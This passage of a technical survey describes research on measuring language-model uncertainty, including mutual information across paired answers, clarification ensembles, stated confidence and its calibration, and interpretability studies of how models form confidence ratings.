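Here p(second) is the probability of the second answer averaged over all the first answers. Mutual information is 0 if the second answer doesn't depend on the first, and grows as the dependence gets stronger. Independent draws from the true distribution have a mutual information of 0, so dependence suggests that the model's distribution differs from the true one.

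Take a model that gives two candidate answers a probability of 0.5 each, and suppose that seeing either one has the same effect:

| Question and behaviour | Chance of repeating the answer shown | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Year, guessing | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| River, ignoring the answer shown | 0.5 | 0 |
| River, inclined to repeat it | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| River, inclined to name another | 0.1 | 0.37 |

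The first value is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The entropy of the first answer is 0.69 in every row, so repeated sampling would show no difference between them, but the test separates the first two rows.

The last two rows show how this method can fail. A model may tend to repeat text from its prompt, or it may respond as if the user wants a different river. Mutual information measures how much the probabilities move, regardless of direction, so a model that names another river for this reason gets the same score as one that is guessing. Checking whether the probability moved towards the answer shown would catch this case, but not the tendency to repeat.

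Incorrect text in the prompt can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question with no added context, with correct context and with incorrect context. On some questions, the incorrect context turned right answers into wrong ones while the measured uncertainty stayed low.

Mutual information reduces this problem by weighting each suggested answer by how often the model generates it. Suppose a model gives 1912 a probability of 0.99, which stays the same when 1912 is added to the prompt but falls to 0.5 when 1913 is added. The mutual information is only 0.015, because the model so rarely generates 1913 itself. For the same reason, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of 0.

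Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested a related method. They first trained a small model on artificial questions with two possible answers. Some questions had a fixed answer, while others got a new random answer each time, and a marker in each question showed its type. The training prompts sometimes repeated a question together with its answer, so the model could learn when copying helps. After training, when the model was unsure of a fixed answer, it adopted whatever answer the prompt supplied, even a wrong one. On the random questions, it ignored the supplied answer.

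For ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues found points where a LLaMA model was uncertain of the next token and put each of its most likely candidates into the prompt in turn. They recorded the lowest entropy any of these produced. Nobody knows the true distribution of such text, so they used a larger LLaMA model as a stand-in. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. The method had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 at identifying these cases, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's own entropy. With Pythia, another family of models, it was close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.54. The results also depended on details of the prompt. In one comparison, removing the marker between the supplied answer and the repeated text lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

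These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the test covered single tokens instead of whole answers. The results show that the signal exists, but give little idea of how well the test would work on a current model.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

An ordinary model won't necessarily respond correctly to an earlier answer. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to do so in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Each training example contains a question and two answers drawn independently from the real source, such as the labels two people gave the same picture. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then the second from the question and the first answer.

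Two independent answers to the same question satisfy

p(second | first, question) = p(second | question)

A model that has the true distribution therefore gains nothing from seeing the first answer. If the model lacks some knowledge, the first answer provides part of what is missing, and training rewards the model for using it.

Johnson and colleagues use a coin as an example. A model can give heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is known to be fair or because it is biased in an unknown direction. Suppose the biased coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing on heads. After one head, the model should raise its probability of another to 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability should stay at 0.5.

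Once trained, the model can treat one of its own guesses as if an expert had given it. For an answer y, the size of the change gives two scores:

variance = p(y) × [p(y | y shown) − p(y)]

confidence = p(y) / p(y | y shown)

For the coin of unknown bias, the variance is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. This is the average squared error of the model's prediction of 0.5, since the true probability is always 0.4 away from it. For the fair coin, the variance is 0.

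The confidence score is higher for the river than for the year. A model that knows French rivers keeps the Loire at 0.25 after seeing an expert give that answer, so its confidence is 1. A model that is guessing among four years would raise the probability of 1912 from 0.25 to 1 after seeing an expert answer 1912, so its confidence is 0.25. If a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the average rate at which it gives answers that the real source would never give is at most 1 minus its average confidence.

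One experiment used pictures that more than 50 people had labelled, so the researchers could compare the estimated variance with the true squared error. The better of the two paired models had a calibration error of 0.009 for this variance, compared with 0.039 for the best other method, an ensemble of eight networks. With extra classes and scrambled pictures, the errors were 0.011 and 0.089.

In a language experiment, a model with 19 million parameters learned to make varied true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Its training data included early digits more often than later ones. The share of false statements was usually at or below the predicted limit, and the confidence score filtered out false statements at least as well as sequence probability or grouping samples by meaning. But the score sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and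 it reached 10,000 or more for a few malformed statements.

The main obstacle is the training data, because ordinary text seldom contains two independent answers to the same prompt, and collecting them for everything a large model might be asked would be expensive. Putting an earlier answer into an ordinary model's prompt imitates the second step without this training, so the guarantees don't apply.

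### Adding clarifications

Answers can also vary because the question is vague. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of such a question. The model under test answers each clarified version several times, and a program splits the entropy of the pooled answers:

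total entropy = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

The first term is the uncertainty that the clarifications remove, and the second is the uncertainty that remains. Hou and colleagues attribute the first to ambiguity and the second mainly to missing knowledge. If the model names each actor half the time on the original question, but always names one actor for one film and the other actor for the other film after clarification, the terms are 0.69 and 0. If it still names each actor half the time for either film, they are 0 and 0.69.

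Cox and colleagues split uncertainty in the same way for rewordings, but they treat disagreement between rewordings as a fault in the model, whereas disagreement between clarifications is treated as ambiguity in the question. The two wordings of the bridge question, with 1912 at 0.9 and 0.1, would give 0.37 for disagreement between the wordings and 0.33 for the uncertainty within each. If a program treated the wordings as clarifications, it would attribute the 0.37 to ambiguity even though the bridge opened in only one year. Unlike Cox and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) attributes disagreement between rewordings to the input, and it measures missing knowledge by comparing several models.

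Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, drawing ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.5. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, some of them ambiguous, the first term identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for this test. Using the dataset's own clarifications instead raised the AUROC to 0.898, so much of the error came from poor clarifications. The total entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.723 on factual questions, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy, and 0.897 on GSM8K, compared with 0.882.

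The later study *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports the reasoning behind the split. It used a second model to read several answers and judge why they disagreed. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty when the judged cause was ambiguity, but had little effect when it was missing knowledge.

The method depends on clarifications that add detail without suggesting an answer. A model that doesn't know when the bridge opened could invent "the bridge of 1912" and "the bridge of 1913", and the method would then count the model's ignorance as ambiguity. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) require a valid clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. The invented clarifications fail this test, but a program can't always detect the failure without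 access to the facts.

Tang and colleagues also point out that an ambiguous question may not be ambiguous for a particular model. A model that has learned about the 2016 film but no other can give only one right answer. Using models from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, they tested whether a score could identify the questions for which the model had learned at least two right answers. Most earlier methods, including clarification ensembles, did little better than chance.

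Their own method asks the model several times to list every plausible answer, has it write a clarification of the question for each one, and then asks each clarified question afresh. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The number of answers kept was the best indicator overall, most clearly on 100 questions with carefully checked answers. This check removed many invented answers, especially from smaller models, but it can't remove a false answer that the model gives every time.

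## Asking the model to state its confidence

The methods so far infer a model's confidence from its answers or their probabilities. A program can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes one or two calls and works with commercial services that return only text, but the reply depends on how the program asks.

### The formats

These invented replies show the main formats, applied to the answer 1912 in the bridge example:

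| Format | Reply | Confidence in 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "1912, 80%" | 0.80 |
| Number in a second call | "80%" | 0.80 |
| P(True) | "True" with probability 0.72, "False" with 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Words | "1912, likely" | Depends on the conversion |
| Several guesses | "1912, 50%; 1913, 35%" | 0.50 |
| Full distribution | "1912, 45%; 1913, 35%; 1915, 10%; another year, 10%" | 0.45 |

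Having the model state its confidence along with its answer adds only a few tokens. Asking for it in a second call takes more tokens, but the program can then ask the model to rate any answer, including one from beam search or another model.

P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The program asks whether a proposed answer is true or false and compares the probabilities of the two options:

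P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If a service hides token probabilities, the program can ask the model to write P(True) as a number, or repeat the question many times and count how often it replies "True".

These ratings apply to a claim, whereas sequence probability applies to a particular wording of it. The answers "1912" and "In 1912" split the probability between them, but the model can rate each at 0.80. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out a similar advantage for questions with several right answers. A model that has learned the rivers of France could rate the Loire and the Seine at 0.99 each, because the ratings don't have to add up to 1. In practice this advantage is unreliable, and stated confidence did badly on such questions in *Why Don't You Know?*.

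Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but a program needs a number for each of them. For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to convert 14 such expressions into percentages. The expressions appeared in sentences about strangers, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", so that people's own knowledge wouldn't affect their replies. Individuals varied, but as a group they ranked the expressions consistently, and seven of ten language models gave similar numbers. When the sentences instead contained checkable claims, whether the claim was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. So if a second model converts the first model's "likely" into a number, that number may partly reflect the second model's own confidence in the claim. A fixed conversion table avoids this problem.

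### What the early studies found

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, ratings were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Listing five of the model's own samples in the prompt before asking about one of them also improved performance on short answers, but helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

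In the same study, replacing the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even after seeing examples of its use.

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write its own confidence. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of arithmetic problem, and used that share as the target for every problem of the type. This is a crude target, because 10 × 10 gets the same low confidence as harder two-digit multiplications. After training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, the model rated its answers to other kinds of problems. The table gives the Brier scores:

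| Source of confidence | Problems with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Normalised probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The model's stated confidence did best on problems such as naming any prime below 208. On multiplication and division, it did no better than using the same confidence for every answer, and the probability the model assigned to its answer did best.

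In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) put the question to chat models without any further training. They used TriviaQA, science exam questions from SciQ and questions that invite common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. These are the calibration errors for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
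| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a second call | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Words, converted by a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Words, converted by measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

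On all three sets, a confidence number given with the answer was better calibrated than agreement between samples, though only slightly on SciQ. Asking for the number in a second call made calibration worse, and having the model reason first didn't help. The method in the last row had an advantage over the others because it based the value of each expression of confidence on how often answers with that expression were right on other questions. GPT-4's results were similar, but Llama-2-70B's gains were smaller and less consistent.

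Xiong and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that they found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also found stated confidence is often too high but tends to improve as models become more capable. The two early studies don't necessarily conflict, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that which score is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

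### Making the model consider other answers

Research has found that people tend to become less overconfident when they think about why they might be wrong. This led Tian and colleagues to ask models for several guesses, each with a probability, and to use the guess with the highest probability as the answer. Asking for four guesses sharply reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error on SciQ and TruthfulQA (see table).

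Some of that gain may have come simply from the model stating lower confidence. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.203, but so did the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, from 0.545 to 0.455. That area depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, and a smaller area is worse. The guesses made the model less overconfident without helping to identify its mistakes.

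Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, go further and ask for a probability distribution over all possible answers. On open questions, where the model can't list every answer, a "none of the above" entry takes the rest of the probability. The table shows calibration errors for GPT-4.1, on up to 1,000 questions from each set:

| Question set | GPT-4.1's accuracy | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
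|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 94% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 81% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| HotpotQA (facts in several steps) | 69% | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnoses) | 64% | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 |
| MedXpertQA (hard medical questions) | 40% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |

The full distribution helped most where the model made many mistakes. Discrimination also improved, with the AUROC on MedXpertQA rising from 0.551 for one number to 0.656 for the distribution. But an error of 0.290 is still large, and a single number was better calibrated on the easy MedQA questions. A single number was also better calibrated for DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA, with an error of 0.029 compared with 0.096 for the distribution.

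Asking for a distribution also made the models write longer reasoning, so it takes more compute than the other formats. Wang, Ma and Liu tested whether more detailed instructions would work as well, and concluded that the gain came from requiring the models to produce a distribution.

### Listing alternatives with Verbalized Sampling

The list of alternatives may be more useful to a program than the probabilities stated with it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model to sample several responses at random from the full distribution and give the probability of each. They designed the method for post-trained models, which often repeat a few typical answers. For example, when they repeatedly asked for the name of a US state, the replies were mostly California, Texas and a few others.

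Their explanation starts with the people whose preferences guide post-training. Across 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable. If this preference enters the reward with weight α, and post-training penalises departures from the base model with weight β, then equally good responses end up with probabilities

p after training ∝ (p before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

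With γ = 2, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, which made 1913 the leading year in the bridge example. Asking for a whole distribution can avoid this effect, because the most typical reply to that request is a varied list.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, collecting 100 answers per question in batches of 20. It produced more of the right answers than direct requests did, and almost all its answers were correct. For US states, the average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

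That last result also shows why these probabilities don't measure confidence. Every state is a correct answer, so California's higher number reflects how often people write about it. The model may not need to give probabilities to produce the list, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 92.4% for the plain request and 89.3% for Verbalized Sampling. Either prompt can supply rival answers for the model to rate, which is useful when a service doesn't offer beam search.

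### Tests of recent models

ConfidenceBench consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and a third quarter ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 each time.

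The researchers used the Brier score, which has a natural reference point here. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% is right a quarter of the time and scores

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, and nearly all its ratings were either about 25% or above 80%.

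The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it helps to compare each model's score with the one it would get by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had reported 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, and lower is better, so its ratings helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Reporting 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's ratings improved on a constant by much more than Gemini's did.

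Some features of the test make small differences hard to interpret. The best-calibrated models gave their answers to the unknowable questions about 25% confidence but were right more often than that, so those questions were probably easier to guess than intended. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, which on average scores the same as random guessing and better than an overconfident mistake. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5, often because the model declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book.

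*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 TriviaQA questions, after the researchers had checked the answer key. The models stated their confidence as a number with each answer. In a second call, they rated the same answer by writing P(True), the probability that it was correct, also as a number. To measure agreement, the researchers drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first.

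| Score | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), written as a number | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Stated confidence did much better here, but using only three samples weakens the agreement method. Three samples allow only four different scores, and most right answers will get the top score, as will any mistake that the model repeats in all three. DeepSeek did this with four of its nine mistakes. Even if every right answer had also received full agreement, those four mistakes would have tied with them and limited the AUROC to 7/9, or 0.78.

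The models also made very few mistakes, nine for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet, so the rating of a single wrong answer can change the AUROC by more than 0.1. The results are good evidence that stated confidence can be useful on short factual questions, but we can't tell from them how large its advantage over agreement is. Averaging the two scores gave no reliable improvement.

Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same answers with two other prompts, a paraphrase and one that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Changing the prompt moved the ratings by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and pushed between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that accepts answers above that threshold would have accepted or rejected those answers depending on the prompt. No prompt was best for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944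 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore keep the exact wording they used to choose it.

### When nearly every answer gets a high number

Many models write only a few different confidence values, most of them high, which is called saturation. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They found similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on three other classification tasks.

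Saturation leaves few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the film review labels left a set that was 97.9% correct. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7% of the labels.

Ties can also make a method look better in tests than it is. A common measure is the area under the same kind of accuracy curve that the PRR uses. A saturated score can reach only a few points on that curve, and some researchers connect them with straight lines, which gives the method credit for thresholds it doesn't have. Agreement among four samples came first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683, because steps credit only the available thresholds. The probability of the label token scored 0.723 either way, because it has hardly any ties.

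If a program can read token probabilities, it can recover finer differences from the digits themselves. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits that the model could have written:

confidence in % = 10 × Σ d × p(tens digit = d) + Σ d × p(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes "85", with probabilities of 0.6 for 8, 0.3 for 9 and 0.1 for 7 as the tens digit, and 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0 as the units digit. The weighted average is 82 + 4.5, or 86.5%. Another answer for which the model writes "85" would usually get a slightly different average. The formula is an approximation, because the model computes the units probabilities only for the tens digit it wrote. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids this by treating each number from 0 to 100 as one token and reading the probabilities of all 101, which requires a vocabulary with a token for each number.

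For the film reviews, averaging increased the number of distinct values from eight to at least 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. Across the four tasks, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736 without extra computation, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and the calibration error barely changed. Averaging breaks ties, but it doesn't correct ratings that are too high overall.

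Reasoning models also rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Each model rated fewer than 5% of its answers below 0.5 and gave high ratings to wrong answers too.

An obvious remedy is reinforcement learning with a reward for good calibration. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The reason lies in how this kind of training works. The model learns only from the ratings it happens to write, and the push towards any particular rating is

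push = probability of writing that rating × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, this push is tiny, even when 30% would be the best rating.

Their solution adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of those answers that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, so the method separates right answers from wrong ones without inflating confidence. Training then uses equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model also practises writing low ratings. The added stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods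 they tested.

### Asking about rival answers

A high confidence rating means little if the model would rate a contradictory answer just as highly. DINCo, the method introduced in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), is based on this idea. An unsure model may rate whatever claim the prompt contains as likely (see the previous section), so it might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

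In its simplest form, the method asks about each rival answer separately and divides by the total:

adjusted confidence = rating of the answer / (sum of the ratings of all the answers)

Suppose a model rates 1912 at 0.85, 1913 at 0.80 and 1915 at 0.35. The ratings add up to 2.00, so the method divides the rating for 1912 by 2.00, which gives a confidence of 0.425. If the total is below 1, the method leaves the rating unchanged, because the right answer may be missing from the list of rivals.

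Each candidate must be rated in a separate call, because a model that sees them all at once can choose numbers that add up to 100%, which hides any contradiction between its ratings. In a test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's separate ratings had a higher total on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

The rival answers come from beam search where possible, and otherwise from a prompt that asks for a list. "1913" and "In 1913" should count as one rival, and "the early 1910s" doesn't contradict an answer of 1912, so a small entailment model gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or are compatible with the answer. Without these weights, the adjusted ratings had a calibration error of 0.358, worse than the original ratings' 0.240.

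The full DINCo score is the average of the adjusted rating and the agreement rate. In the main tests, it used five rivals and five samples:

| Method | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Sequence probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
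| P(True) adjusted for rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Full DINCo | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, DINCo with 10 calls also did better than agreement among 100 samples, so the ratings of rival answers provide information that more sampling doesn't.

On the harder SimpleQA questions, DINCo's advantage was mainly in calibration. Sequence probability, which needs only one answer, ranked GPT-4.1's answers slightly better than DINCo did, with an AUROC of 0.800. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version of DINCo for services that hide token probabilities, in which the model writes its confidence as a number and is prompted for rival answers. For GPT-4.1, this version was better calibrated than agreement among repeated samples, but its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. A user who can see only the text and wants to find the likeliest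 mistakes would have done better with repeated sampling.

Like the agreement rate, DINCo misses consistent mistakes. If a model rates the wrong year at 0.95 and every other year near 0, DINCo hardly changes the 0.95.

### A multiple-choice question made from samples

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) shows the model its competing answers together. The model first answers greedily, then draws eight more samples. A small entailment model groups the answers by meaning, and one answer from each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as the last option. The program then gives this question to the original model and reads the probability of the greedy answer's letter.

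For the bridge, the options might be (A) 1913, (B) 1912, (C) 1915 and (D) None of the above, and the probability of "A" would be the confidence in 1913. Because the model chooses only one letter, it has to divide its probability among the options. The confidence comes from token probabilities, so the model can't default to writing a common number such as 95%.

Cao and colleagues tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the AUROC shows that both the samples and the grouping mattered:

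| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Options from grouped samples | 0.932 | 0.841 |
| Options from ungrouped samples | 0.895 | 0.761 |
| No samples, equivalent to P(True) | 0.840 | 0.728 |

Without grouping, an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. The Brier score also improved, from an average of 0.156 for P(True) to 0.092 on TriviaQA. With Qwen2.5-32B, two extra samples gave results comparable to those of methods that used up to sixteen.

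The Qwen3 and Gemma models in these tests were base models, so the method may work less well after post-training, which often concentrates the answer-letter probabilities on one option. The greedy answer is listed first, so option order could also affect the results, as it did in Ding's tests. When all the samples agree, the only other option is "None of the above", which Kadavath and colleagues found their largest model chose too rarely.

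## What a stated confidence reports

Suppose a model answers the bridge question with "1912, 80%". The 80% could be an estimate of how often the model would give that answer, which would make it too high, because the output distribution gives 1912 a probability of 45%. It could be an estimate of the chance that 1912 is correct. It could also be a stock figure that the model writes after almost any answer.

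Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities doesn't settle what it reports. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared them for two models that translated text, and found that the two performed about equally well but had little or no correlation with each other. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence sometimes ranked answers much as token probabilities did. But asking a model to report its internal probabilities did not make it do so, and a change in the prompt's tone could raise the stated confidence without making it more informative. More direct evidence comes from inside the network.

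### A signal that forms before anyone asks

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute a list of numbers for each token in each of many layers. These numbers, called activations, depend only on that token and the ones before it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this fact to find out when Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms its confidence. Their prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the answer Gemma had given, a line break and a request to rate the answer in words such as "almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and Gemma's rating followed. The activations at the line break can't reflect the request, because the request comes after it. If those activations influence the rating, the network must have assessed the answer before the request.

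The first experiment used steering, which adds to the activations a direction that separates high confidence ratings from low ones. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon did too, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first token.

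The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with average values, so the network no longer had access to the answer, and the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the original rating. Restoring them at the final colon in late layers brought back nearly all of it, as expected, since the network computes its output directly from that position.

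Noising, the reverse test, leaves the answer intact and replaces the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. Doing this at either the line break or the final colon partly disrupted the rating, so the network relies on both positions but probably uses other routes as well.

Kumaran and colleagues swapped the activations at the line break between questions to test whether they represent the confidence in an answer or the answer itself. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised a low rating. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings changed the rating less.

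They also blocked the paths that carry information between tokens. Blocking the direct path from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. Blocking the path from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and the effect came in earlier layers. So the main route runs from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. The line break played the same role with numerical ratings, on two other question sets and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the tests also gave the same result in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

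These experiments are good evidence that the rating reflects a signal inside the network and isn't just a habit of speech, but it's less clear what that signal measures. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the network assesses how well the answer fits the question in a richer way than those measures capture.

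But the extra information may not be about correctness. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The extra information could reflect how familiar the topic is, for example, or how the model's answers are distributed over meanings, which the probability of a single text doesn't capture.

### How the number can go wrong

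Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise the ratings of wrong answers. They had the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer factual questions and rate each answer from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They concentrated on cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning that it had been much stronger for the model's own wrong answer than for the correct one.

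A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the difference. They act on the last token of the prompt, where Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma turns its signal into a rating. In Qwen, about 3,000 of 528,000 possible connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections cut the preference for high numbers by 74 to 79% in the two models.

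Steering the ten most important components lowered the calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings would also reduce this error, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ratings became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

The experiment also doesn't prove that the components misreport the model's own uncertainty. A model can rate a wrong answer above the correct one because its output distribution favours the wrong answer. Suppose the bridge opened in 1915, but the model gives 1912 a probability of 45% and 1915 only 10%. A number that matched the output distribution perfectly would fall from 45% to 10% when 1915 replaced 1912 in the prompt.

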